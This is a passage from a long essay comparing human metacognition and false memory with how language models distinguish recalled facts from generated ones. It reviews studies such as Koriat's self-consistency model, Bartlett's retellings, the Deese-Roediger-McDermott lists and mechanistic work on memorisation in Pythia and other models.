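Koriat later proposed a self-consistency model of how people become confident when they choose between answers. A person who doesn't immediately know the answer draws a small sample of considerations from memory, such as facts, associations or hunches. The person chooses the answer that most of these considerations favour, and is more confident the more the considerations agree. A language model's intrinsic confidence is a similar signal.

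People who share a culture have learned many of the same things, so they draw on similar considerations. Confidence should therefore be highest for the answer that most people would choose, whether or not it is right.

Suppose people have to say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Sydney is larger and more famous, and people have seen it more often on television. Say that each consideration favours Sydney with probability 0.7, that each person draws five, and that confidence equals the share that agree with the chosen answer. The probability that k of the five favour Sydney is

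P(k) = [5! / (k!(5 − k)!)] × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ

which gives the following results:

| Considerations for Sydney | Considerations for Canberra | Share of people | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 16.8% | Sydney | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 36.0% | Sydney | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 30.9% | Sydney | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 13.2% | Canberra | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.8% | Canberra | 80% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.2% | Canberra | 100% |

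When asked for the capital of Australia, about 84% of people wrongly answer Sydney, with an average confidence of 77%. The 16% who correctly answer Canberra are less confident, averaging 64%. The AUROC is 0.26, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a listener who heard both answers and trusted the more confident person would usually be misled.

If the considerations instead favour the right answer with the same probability of 0.7, as they might for a question about a country whose largest city is its capital, the popular answer is correct and the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.74. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, right and wrong answers have the same spread of confidence, and the AUROC is 0.5. The people in this example think in the same way throughout, so whether their self-knowledge appears good, no better than chance or worse than chance depends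 only on which questions the researcher chose.

On this model, people are usually more confident when they are right because most of what they have learned about ordinary questions supports the correct answer. The model fits less well when someone simply remembers the answer. A person who learned in school that Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't seem to weigh Sydney's fame against it, because that one fact is enough to answer the question.

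### Familiar problems and language models

A language model might also mistake familiarity for ability. If its training data contained many worked solutions to one kind of problem, it might judge that it can solve such problems when it can only repeat those solutions. Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue in *Mirage of Mastery* that this happens.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it rated difficult but within its ability. It then assessed each problem again, and the researchers kept only those it still rated feasible. Next, they rewrote each problem three times. Another model replaced technical terms with related ones, translation software put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. Finally, the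 original model had to solve each new version or label it infeasible.

The researchers reasoned that a model that could really solve the first version should also accept the others, since all of them needed the same reasoning. Their main measure, MIRAGE, is the share of rewritten problems that the model declared infeasible. They used 34 original problems in each field, giving 408 rewritten problems per model.

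| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Even Claude, the most consistent of the four, rejected nearly half of the rewritten problems. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence came from memorised solutions. They also suggest that the effect is strongest in science and medicine because textbooks in those fields repeat standard terms and problems. However, Mistral's score for medicine was its lowest.

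The models' judgements were unstable, but this is weak evidence that memorisation was the cause. The researchers did not check whether the original problems, or anything like them, appeared in the training data. They had also asked for problems just inside the limit of what the model could do, where a small change might reasonably alter its judgement. Some rewritten problems may have been harder or even impossible, since changing numbers by 15% can make a problem's data inconsistent. The researchers checked only a tenth of the sample by hand.

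The researchers also didn't test the unchanged problems with the prompt they used for the rewritten ones, so the wording alone may have caused some of the reversals. When the models first confirmed that a problem was feasible, the prompt described it as "a simple task". The later prompt told the model that it understood its own boundaries, and asked for a solution as well as a verdict. The researchers didn't report whether the models' solutions were right, either. A model that rejected a problem it couldn't solve would have been showing good self-knowledge, even if it had wrongly accepted the original.

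The results also contain an inconsistency. A second measure, SKEW, is the share of pairs within each set of four versions, including the original, on which the model's verdicts differed. Every original counted as feasible, so a set with at least one rejected version must have different verdicts on at least half its pairs. Mistral rejected 96% of its rewritten science problems, so its SKEW score for science should be at least 0.48, but the paper gives 0.34.

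A more convincing experiment would measure a model's confidence and success on problems known to be in its training data and on equally hard problems known not to be. If memorisation inflates self-knowledge, confidence should rise more than success on variants of the memorised problems. Kadavath and colleagues did compare P(IK) with actual success, and found that it transferred poorly from trivia to some other tasks, as one would expect if the model had learned cues that worked mainly for trivia.

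### When cues and knowledge come apart

The inferential view predicts that self-knowledge will be as accurate as the cues it is based on. Familiarity is a good guide when a person can answer most of the questions that feel familiar. The view also predicts that people will be overconfident when a question is familiar but they don't know the answer, and underconfident when they know the answer but it comes slowly or the question looks strange.

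If these errors come from misleading cues, many people should also make the same ones, because the same names are famous and the same wrong answers come easily to them. A faulty monitor might instead miss some stored answers at random, in which case different people would make different mistakes.

The two views are harder to tell apart when the cues are accurate. A strong memory trace makes an answer come quickly, so someone who relies on speed indirectly measures the trace's strength. Defenders of the inferential view can also explain almost any accurate judgement by suggesting a cue that nobody has measured. The most useful experiments therefore change a cue while leaving the relevant knowledge alone, as Reder and Ritter did. In their experiment, seeing a problem's numbers in other problems made people expect to know its answer, which would not have happened if they could read their memories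 directly.

The views also imply different remedies for confident errors. If trace access is right, better incentives should help. On the inference view, they would not help someone whose considerations all favour Sydney as Australia's capital, because that person has no hidden doubt to report. Learning that many capitals are not their country's largest city might help, because the person would then rely less on Sydney's fame.

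## The view that remembering is itself a kind of generating

The monitor in Hart's theory can work only if retrieving an answer differs from making one up, and the inferential view assumes that difference too. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that the difference is so clear. They think a person remembers an event by constructing it anew, through the same process that produces imagined events. If they are right, even an honest reasoner often can't say whether it retrieved or generated an answer, because every memory is partly generated.

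### A ghost story retold

The classic evidence comes from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. He had English readers study "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and write it down from memory after various delays. In the tale, warriors in a canoe ask two young men to join a raid, and one goes. During the fight his companions say he has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides they must be ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone he went with the ghosts. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

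The readers' versions were shorter and more conventional. In one written twenty hours after reading, which Bartlett printed in *Remembering* (1932), the canoe becomes a boat and the ghosts become the enemy. The wounded man is "some one", so the hero's death no longer has a cause. The reader kept the black thing coming out of the hero's mouth, but placed it before his fall instead of after it.

Bartlett explained such changes with what he called a schema, an organised mass of past experience. A reader keeps a general attitude to the story and a few striking details, then builds a version around them that fits what the reader already knows. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction" and is hardly ever exact.

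Bartlett published sample retellings rather than totals, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his finding that the same person's errors increase over time. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and tested readers after fifteen minutes, a week and, where possible, six months. According to course notes by Van Selst (2013), the replication worked, and readers forgot the story over time and introduced rationalisations and distortions.

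Repeated recall doesn't always damage a memory, though. In an experiment with word lists, *Bartlett revisited* found that people who recalled a list several times remembered as many words each time. Recall fell markedly only when each person passed the list on to the next. Bartlett also thought memory could be accurate. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that his own examples include impressively detailed and accurate recall, which he explained with the same theory. A person can construct an accurate memory, just as they can correctly reconstruct Lindgren's country from the name of a province.

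### Remembering the past and imagining the future

In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed a reason why memory would work this way. People use memory to plan, and the future rarely repeats the past exactly. If memory stores pieces of experience and recombines them, a person can picture next week's dinner by combining past dinners, a familiar kitchen and a new guest. Memory that only replayed recordings would not allow this. The drawback of recombining is that people sometimes put the pieces together wrongly when trying to remember.

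Two kinds of evidence support the proposal. Tulving had described a patient with amnesia who could neither recall events from his own life nor say what he might do the next day. Addis, Schacter and Alana Wong scanned people's brains while they thought of past or future events in response to a word. Brain activity for past and future events overlapped strongly while people were filling in an event's details, but differed more while they were first coming up with the event.

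The overlap doesn't rule out retrieval. Imagining a dinner requires a kitchen and a guest from memory, so the results would be the same if people retrieved pieces in both tasks and then assembled them. Schacter and Addis reject only the idea that people retrieve whole events. A monitor could still detect that the kitchen came from memory, but this would not show that the dinner took place.

### Whether remembering requires a trace

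The philosopher Kourken Michaelian took the idea further in his simulation theory, which he presented in a book in 2016. On this theory, a person remembers an event if two conditions hold:

- The person now has a representation of the event.
- A properly working system for constructing episodes produced this representation, while aiming to represent something from the person's own past.

Neither condition requires a stored trace of the event. On this theory, remembering is a kind of imagining that is about the past and usually accurate. The theory therefore implies that even an adult who knows about a childhood accident only from family stories could come to remember it, if the system builds the scene from those stories in its normal way.

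The main rival is the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966. They held that someone remembers an event only if they experienced it, their memory represents it accurately enough, and the experience left a trace that later helped to produce the memory. In one of their examples, a painter sincerely believes he is inventing a farmyard scene, but his parents recognise it as a real farmyard he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher say that he is remembering the farmyard.

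In another of their examples, a man tells a friend about an accident he was in, then loses all memory of it after a blow to the head. The friend repeats the details to him, and later he describes the accident correctly. His experience caused his description by way of the friend, but he seems to be repeating what he heard. To rule out such cases, they require the causal chain to run through a trace inside the person. Michaelian can accept that the man remembers, provided his memory system is working properly again.

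The simulation theory fits the fact that people build later information into their memories, but it has trouble explaining why memory is reliable. Knowing what usually happens at dinners isn't enough to work out that a particular guest spilled soup on a particular evening. A system that regularly gets such details right must get the information from somewhere, and usually the only candidate is something retained from the evening itself. Michaelian accepts that stored information normally contributes to remembering and denies only that it is required, so much of the dispute is about which cases should be called "remembering".

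The two theories disagree more sharply about what a perfect monitor would look for. On the causal theory, it would look for a trace, which a person can have without knowing it, as the painter did. On the simulation theory, it would look for signs that the system is directed at the past and working well, which brings the theory close to the inferential view. Only experiments can answer the separate question of whether people notice the details they have added.

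### One process for every answer

The corresponding argument about language models is that a model has no separate step for looking up a fact, and so no step that could detect that the fact is missing. It uses the same layers, formula and random sampling to produce Lindgren's real birthplace and a false birthplace for an invented woman. Training rewarded it for predicting text in both cases. On this view, a true answer is a prediction that happens to match the world, so the model has no act of retrieval to detect.

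The argument describes the outer loop correctly, but the same loop can contain different calculations, and it did in the older models that Saynova and colleagues tested. When they stopped GPT-2 XL from carrying information about the subject's name to the point where it produces the answer, the answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall, about 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text that stated no fact. They also trained a very small network to use their causal tracing results to distinguish between exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

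### Exact copies of training text

Even a word-for-word copy of a training text need not come from a stored copy. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and publicly available training data. They counted a passage as memorised if a model that received its first 32 tokens produced exactly the next 32. They then sorted the memorised passages into three groups:

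- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- Reconstruction covers passages that repeat themselves or count upwards, such as some chapter lists. A model can continue these without having seen them, so this is close to what other researchers would call generation.
- Recollection covers the rest, which are rare passages without such a pattern.

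Recollection made up 4.49% of what the smallest model had memorised and 11.34% of what the largest had. Different factors also predicted memorisation in each group. Additional duplicates made a rare passage more likely to be memorised, but hardly mattered once a passage had six. An unusual opening helped with recitation and recollection, probably because it led to only one continuation in the training data. It didn't help with reconstruction, where a predictable opening can be enough to start the pattern.

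These differences are between the texts, and they don't prove that the model processes each group differently. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, examined attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, in three of the Pythia models. They trained a second network to sort passages into the three groups above and a fourth for text that was not memorised, using these weights alone. The network's F1 score, which penalises both missed passages and false alarms and is 100 for perfect sorting, was 64.7 for the worst group. The network often confused recollection with the other groups.

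Dentan and colleagues got much better results when they sorted passages into three groups: not memorised, guessed and recalled. The worst of these scored 89.0, and the advantage over four-group schemes remained after they corrected for the smaller number of choices. A passage counted as guessed if the model could infer most of its continuation from its opening. By this measure, a considerable share of apparently memorised text is guesswork that happens to match the original.

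However, the sorting may have been easier than it looks. Many guessed passages repeat themselves, and repetition produces visible diagonal lines in the attention weights, so the second network may have detected repetitive text rather than a distinct process. Both studies also cover only exact copying, while most factual answers reword a fact.

### Facts and calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind a model's answers. They tested two of the company Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced each answer:

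influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L(x) describes how training on the document pushes the weights. H describes how sharply the overall error curves as the weights change, and multiplying the gradient by H's inverse estimates how far the weights would move. If f is the log-probability of the answer, ∇f gives the effect of that movement on the log-probability. The formula thus approximates, without retraining the model, what would happen if the document counted for slightly more in training.

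For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, which probably explains its lower figure for those. Each factual question also depended on mostly different documents, while mathematical problems of the same type tended to depend on the same ones, many of which demonstrated a method. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope.

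For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues did find the answer to an intermediate step in the sample, in documents outside the top 500. But the 5 million documents were a small part of the training data, so the researchers may have missed rare documents that mattered more. The method also covered only the MLP layers and left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

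If facts and calculations depend on different training documents, they might also depend on different parts of the network. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing activity across its layers, MLP neurons and attention heads on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. They found 239 heads that consistently favoured recall and 219 that consistently favoured reasoning. They then switched off the components that seemed most important for each task.

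| Components switched off | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

With 30 prompts of each kind, a fall of 15 percentage points means only four or five more wrong answers. According to the paper's summary, the same pattern holds for three families of models, but the experiments described in the paper used only Qwen. The summary also says that early layers serve recall and late layers serve reasoning, but only three layers consistently favoured reasoning, and two of them were near the start of the network. Some of the reasoning prompts hardly required reasoning. For example, a model could answer from memory which continent Paris is in, without using the prompt's statements that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe.

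Both of these studies compare facts with reasoning, rather than a remembered birthplace with an invented one. The latter distinction is harder for a user to make, and only Saynova and colleagues came close to testing it. All the models are also small or old by 2026 standards. The proportions may not carry over to larger models, since the share of recollection in Pythia more than doubled with size. The case for a real internal difference may carry over better, because Ruis and colleagues found a stronger contrast between facts and mathematics in their larger model.

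### How much of an answer depends on a trace

The evidence from models suggests something closer to a scale than to a single uniform process or two sharply separate ones. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this when they edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B to remove weight directions that matter little on average across many texts. Such directions can still matter a great deal for a few texts, so removing them should damage specific memories more than general skills. The researchers then measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

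| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model remained about as accurate at naming a country's largest city, a fact common in training data, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Rare facts seem to depend on weights used for little else, while common facts are spread across weights that serve many purposes.

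The edit damaged mathematics more than factual recall, so the order of the tasks isn't a pure measure of retrieval. In one problem, the edited model reasoned correctly about three flocks of sheep but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or a precise method of calculating that few other tasks use, and Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

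Even so, the edit suggests a practical way to test how far an answer depends on a trace, by removing the trace and seeing how much of the answer remains. The influence formula concerns a similar dependence on the original document, and Martin and Deutscher's causal condition concerns dependence on the original experience. In each case, the dependence can be partial. In the retelling that Bartlett printed, the black thing from the dying man's mouth came from the story, and the reader supplied the ghostly enemy. A language model's biography of an obscure writer could likewise combine a stored birthplace with an invented date. A single feeling of knowing, or a single confidence score for the whole biography, can't distinguish the stored parts from the invented ones.

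## Whether people can tell true memories from constructed ones

To test whether people notice what they have added to a memory, researchers have to know what happened. They usually arrange the event themselves, for example by reading out a list of words. When they can't, they collect people's accounts soon after the event and compare them with what the same people remember later.

### The missing word

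In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a method that the psychologist James Deese had published in 1959. An experimenter reads out a list such as this one:

*bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*

All these words suggest "sleep", which is not on the list. Students then wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used longer lists. They recalled it at least as often as words from the middle of the list.

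In the second experiment, after hearing each list, the students either recalled its words or did arithmetic. They later took a recognition test and marked each word they called old as remembered or known, using Tulving's distinction.

| Word | After hearing the list, students | Called old | Remembered | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | recalled it | 79% | 57% | 22% |
| On the list | did arithmetic | 65% | 41% | 24% |
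| Missing word | recalled the list | 81% | 58% | 23% |
| Missing word | did arithmetic | 72% | 38% | 34% |

After hearing and recalling a list, students claimed to remember hearing the word missing from it as often as they claimed to remember the real ones, so no one could have told the two kinds of word apart from these claims alone. When students hadn't heard the list, they called its missing word "old" (previously heard) only 16% of the time.

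*How gist and association affect false memory* reports that the illusion is robust across many procedures and groups of people. Its strength depends heavily on the list, however. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999) tested 36 lists designed to produce the illusion. At least 60% of people falsely recalled "sleep" and "window" after the relevant lists, but only 10% falsely recalled "king".

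It is less clear that people construct these memories during the test. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* attributes them partly to activation that spreads from the listed words to the missing one as people listen. A student who hears "bed" and "tired" may think of "sleep", then later retrieve that thought and mistake it for a word the experimenter said, which would be a failure of source monitoring. Alternatively, the student may store only the gist of the list and accept any word that fits it, which is closer to reconstruction but would lead to the same report.

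People have some information that distinguishes the listed words from the missing ones. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students gave their highest confidence rating to 75% of the listed words and 58% of the missing ones. In *Evaluating characteristics of false memories*, Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997) asked people to rate what their memories contained, and found that memories of missing words included less detail about how the word had sounded. Asking only whether someone remembers a word can miss this difference.

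### Imagined actions

Imagining a whole event can also make people more confident that it happened. In *Imagination Inflation*, Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) asked students how likely it was that various things had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, the students imagined some of these events and then rated the whole list again. Of the students who imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it.

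Garry and colleagues could not check what had happened in the students' childhoods, so for some students, imagining the event may have revived a real memory. Goff and Roediger (1998) removed this uncertainty in *Imagination inflation for action events*. In the first session, people heard descriptions of simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and performed some of them. In a later session, they imagined actions up to five times each. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to claim later that they had performed it in the first session. Repeated imagining probably added the kind of sensory detail that people use as evidence of a real event.

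Some people seem to add this detail more readily than others. *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants saw either pictures of common objects or only their names. While reading names they later misremembered as pictures, people prone to visual imagery had more activity in a visual area of the brain than other participants.

### Hearing about the Challenger

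Psychologists call a vivid memory of learning shocking news a flashbulb memory. The morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students to write down how they had heard about it. They questioned 44 of the students again about two and a half years later and reported the results in *Phantom Flashbulbs* (1992).

Neisser and Harsch scored each later account from 0 to 7 for its agreement with the original on points such as where the student had been and who had told them. The average was 2.95, and 11 students scored zero. The students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5, and confidence had a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy, too weak to rule out chance in a group of this size. When the researchers then showed students their original accounts, nobody recovered the lost memory, and some insisted that the later version was right.

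Many of the errors involved television. Only 21% of the students had first heard the news from television, but 45% later remembered it that way. Those who misremembered had probably seen the explosion on television later that day, so some of their memories may have been real but assigned to the wrong moment. As with the word lists, a false account can contain a good deal of retrieved material.

Memory for any ordinary day would also fade over two and a half years, so the study doesn't show that shocking news makes memory worse. Talarico and Rubin (2003) compared the two kinds of memory in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*. On 12 September 2001, they asked 54 students about an ordinary recent event and about how they had heard of the previous day's terrorist attacks, then questioned them again up to 32 weeks later. Both memories became inconsistent at about the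 same rate, but the students' confidence stayed high for their memories of the attacks and declined for those of the ordinary event.

### Colours that drift towards a prototype

There is also evidence that people become less confident as a memory becomes more distorted. Kerrén, Zhao and Griffiths (2024), in *A reduction in self-reported confidence accompanies the recall of memories distorted by prototypes*, ran six experiments with 218 people. They studied memories distorted by prototypes, which are typical examples of a category. Someone who sees an apple in an unusual orange-red, for instance, may later remember it as closer to an ordinary red.

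In most of the experiments, people learned the colours of about ten objects at a time. They marked each colour on a colour bar while they could still see the object, then did ten subtractions. Afterwards, they saw each object without its original colour, marked the colour they remembered, and said whether they were sure, unsure or guessing. Kerrén and colleagues combined "unsure" and "guessing" because people used them less often.

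The researchers then had to measure how far each memory had moved towards a prototype. People may have different prototypes, so a program grouped each person's colour choices into clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as a prototype. It left out the response it was about to score, so that a response could not help create its own prototype. The score was then an angle based on two distances:

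θ = arctan(distance from the original colour / distance from the nearest prototype)

Suppose the original colour is at position 100 on the bar and the nearest prototype is at 140. A person who marks 110 is 10 away from the original and 30 from the prototype, which gives an angle of about 18°. A person who marks 130 gets about 72°. The researchers used the colour people had marked while looking at the object as the original, to keep errors of perception out of the memory score.

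In the first experiment, people's responses were closer to the prototypes when they were less confident, and this relationship was much stronger when they answered from memory than when they could see the object. Confidence accounted for 79% of the variation in distortion left after the researchers set aside the other factors and stable differences between people (partial eta squared = 0.79). Partial eta squared was between 0.79 and 0.85 in the next four experiments, including one that used locations instead of colours.

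These effects are very large, but they describe averages. A high value means nearly everyone's unsure answers were more distorted on average than their sure ones. A listener can't use it to judge how likely a particular sure answer is to be distorted, and Kerrén and colleagues did not report a measure that would allow this, such as AUROC.

The score also makes it hard to separate distortion towards a prototype from error in general, because a response between the original colour and the prototype gets closer to the prototype as it gets further from the original. People may therefore have been less confident simply because they remembered the colour less well. Kerrén and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the responses that fell between the original and its nearest prototype. This ruled out one version of the problem, in which people who had forgotten a colour guessed a typical one,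 but error and distortion towards the prototype still increase together in the remaining responses.

Their other experiments tested the cause more directly. If people chose a typical colour because they felt unsure, stating their confidence first might change their choice, but the order made no detectable difference. In the fifth experiment, half of the colours came from narrow ranges, so they were close to a prototype from the start. People were sure of 59.2% of these colours and 63.8% of the colours from broader ranges. The researchers concluded that people sense how typical the stored memory is. But colours from a narrow range are also more alike, so people may have been less sure because they found them harder to keep apart.

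In the sixth experiment, people predicted, while learning a colour, whether they would remember it. Their predictions were related to later distortion, but the effect of confidence fell to 0.11. Most of the useful information apparently became available only when they tried to remember the colour.

These results seem to conflict with the false memories for word lists, where people were often confident. Kerrén and colleagues suggest that the kind of test explains the difference. In a recognition test, the experimenter presents a typical item, and its familiarity makes people confident. In a recall test, people have to produce the item themselves, and may notice that they can't distinguish it from a general idea of the category. This fits the confidence ratings in Roediger and McDermott's experiments, which came from recognition tests. It explains less well why students had already written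 "sleep" on their recall sheets despite instructions not to guess. The material may matter more than the kind of test. A remembered colour can be slightly wrong, and confidence can fall as the memory becomes less precise, but a word is either on the list or not, and a person can remember the wrong word very clearly.

Kerrén and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they also suggest that a person's own prototypes are unlikely to distort eyewitness reports unnoticed. Their participants remembered colours and places after a few minutes, and felt less sure when they were wrong. They did not have to say which part of a memory they had filled in. Neisser and Harsch's students, by contrast, were confident after years in which they could have retold the story many times.

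### Telling sights from mental images

Some confusions between real and imagined events may begin during perception, before a memory forms. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. They all mistook the pictures for things they were imagining.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a modern version online. People imagined tilted stripes while looking at flickering visual noise. On the tenth and last trial, faint real stripes appeared, either at the imagined tilt or at right angles to it. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would have started looking for them.

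Of the people who saw the tilt they were imagining, 41% said that the stripes were real, compared with 25% of those who saw the other tilt. Perky's results would suggest the opposite, since a person who is already imagining the stripes has a ready explanation for seeing them. Dijkstra and Fleming proposed instead that imagined and perceived signals combine:

S = V + αX

V is the strength of the mental image, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, and α is the weight given to that signal. A person judges the stripes to be real if the total, S, is above a threshold. In this model, the person has access only to S and can't inspect V and X separately.

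The model also predicts that people who think the stripes are real will report more vivid imagery. They did, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.16 for people who thought the same stripes were imaginary. They might have mistakenly rated the real stripes instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment without showing any stripes. About 12% of the final sample still reported real stripes, and these people had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others had.

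When real stripes matched the imagined ones, people who wrongly dismissed them had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than people who recognised them as real. If V simply adds to the total and everyone uses the same threshold, vivid imagers should have dismissed the stripes less often. They may have learned to set a higher threshold because their mental images are usually strong.

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people notice such mistakes. Participants looked for stripes, sometimes while imagining the same stripes. Imagining them made people somewhat more willing to say that stripes were present. In the second experiment, with 111 people, the averages correspond to reporting stripes on about 74% of the trials that had them, up from 70%, and on about 13% of the trials that didn't, up from 11%.

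In the second experiment, people became slightly more confident in their reports of stripes when imagery was affecting them, with confidence rising from about 51 to 54 out of 100. If they had known about the influence, their confidence should have fallen. In the first experiment, confidence did not reliably change, so the evidence is stronger for a lack of awareness than for increased confidence. Most people correctly said afterwards that imagining the stripes had made them more likely to report seeing them, but they had not used this general knowledge to correct individual answers. The size of the effect they described was also unrelated to how much imagery had influenced them.

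Brain imaging offers some clues about how people make these judgements. The fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, is active both when people see something and when they imagine it, Dijkstra told Live Science (*Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality*, 2025). According to a commentary by Nakamura and Lau, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025), a 2025 experiment by Dijkstra and her colleagues found that judgements of reality depend on signals in this area, which higher brain regions monitor.

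To tell imagining from perceiving, the brain has to weigh several imperfect cues, not just signal strength, much as the source monitoring framework proposes for memories. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that imagining is useful because it draws on what the perceptual system has learned, for example about how a sofa would look turned sideways in a doorway. Using the same system for imagining and perceiving makes confusion possible. The effort of forming an image could be another cue, but some images arise without effort, and people also use effort when they attend to real things.

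People also may not be able to use a difference in brain activity to tell whether they are remembering or imagining. According to *Defining imagination*, areas that process context respond more strongly when people remember events than when they imagine future ones, while the front of the hippocampus shows the opposite pattern. But the people in these experiments knew which task they were doing, so the same difference might not appear when someone sincerely remembers an event that never took place.

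### Mistaking other people's ideas for one's own

People also make the opposite error, believing they created something they actually retrieved. Brown and Murphy (1989) studied this in *Cryptomnesia*, another name for unconscious plagiarism. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories such as sports or musical instruments. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and after that to produce new ones that nobody had mentioned.

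The students repeated other people's examples in both tasks, even though they were instructed not to. In the first experiment, about 7% of the examples they claimed as their own and 9% of their supposedly new ones came from someone else. They were most likely to take an example from the person who had spoken just before them, perhaps because they were preparing their own answer and paid less attention to who was speaking. Some of the errors may have been guesses, since the students had to give a fixed number of answers.

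Working on someone else's idea makes people more likely to mistake it for their own. In Stark, Perfect and Newstead's *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005), groups thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. People who then thought of ways to improve another person's idea were more likely to remember it as their own a week later than people who only imagined it. The improvements were theirs, and remembering the effort probably made the whole idea seem theirs too.

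People can also mistake information they looked up on the internet for something they already knew. In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), Adrian Ward reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory than those who answered unaided. They also wrongly predicted that they would do better on a later test without the internet.

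Ward argues that search results arrive so quickly that people don't notice how little they could have recalled alone. When he slowed the results down, the effect disappeared. This fits the evidence that people assume they know an answer when it comes easily. The error is hard to correct from experience because people who always have a search engine at hand rarely find out what they would have remembered without it.

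### Patients who act on false memories

Monitoring fails much more severely in some people with brain damage. *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality* (Armin Schnider, 2003) describes a hospital patient who insisted on leaving to feed her baby, although her child was more than thirty years old. She believed what she said and acted on it.

The memory was probably real but belonged to another time. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) tested this in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*. Patients looked through a series of pictures and pointed out any that had already appeared in it. They then repeated the task with the same pictures in a new series, and had to ignore having seen them all before. Patients who acted on their confabulations made many more false alarms in later series, while other patients with amnesia did not. The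 patients who acted on their confabulations could recognise the pictures but couldn't tell whether they had seen them a moment ago or in an earlier round.

A person can also have normal numbers of false memories but unusual confidence in them. *The Importance of Metamemory Functioning to the Pathogenesis of Psychosis* (Eisenacher and Zink, 2017) reviews experiments on schizophrenia, which involves delusions more often than confabulation of this kind. In one experiment, 35 patients and 34 healthy people falsely recognised similar numbers of pictures, but the patients were more confident in their errors, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. Several of the reviewed experiments found no relation between such overconfidence and the strength of patients' delusions, so overconfidence may not be a cause of delusions.

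### What makes the judgement easier or harder

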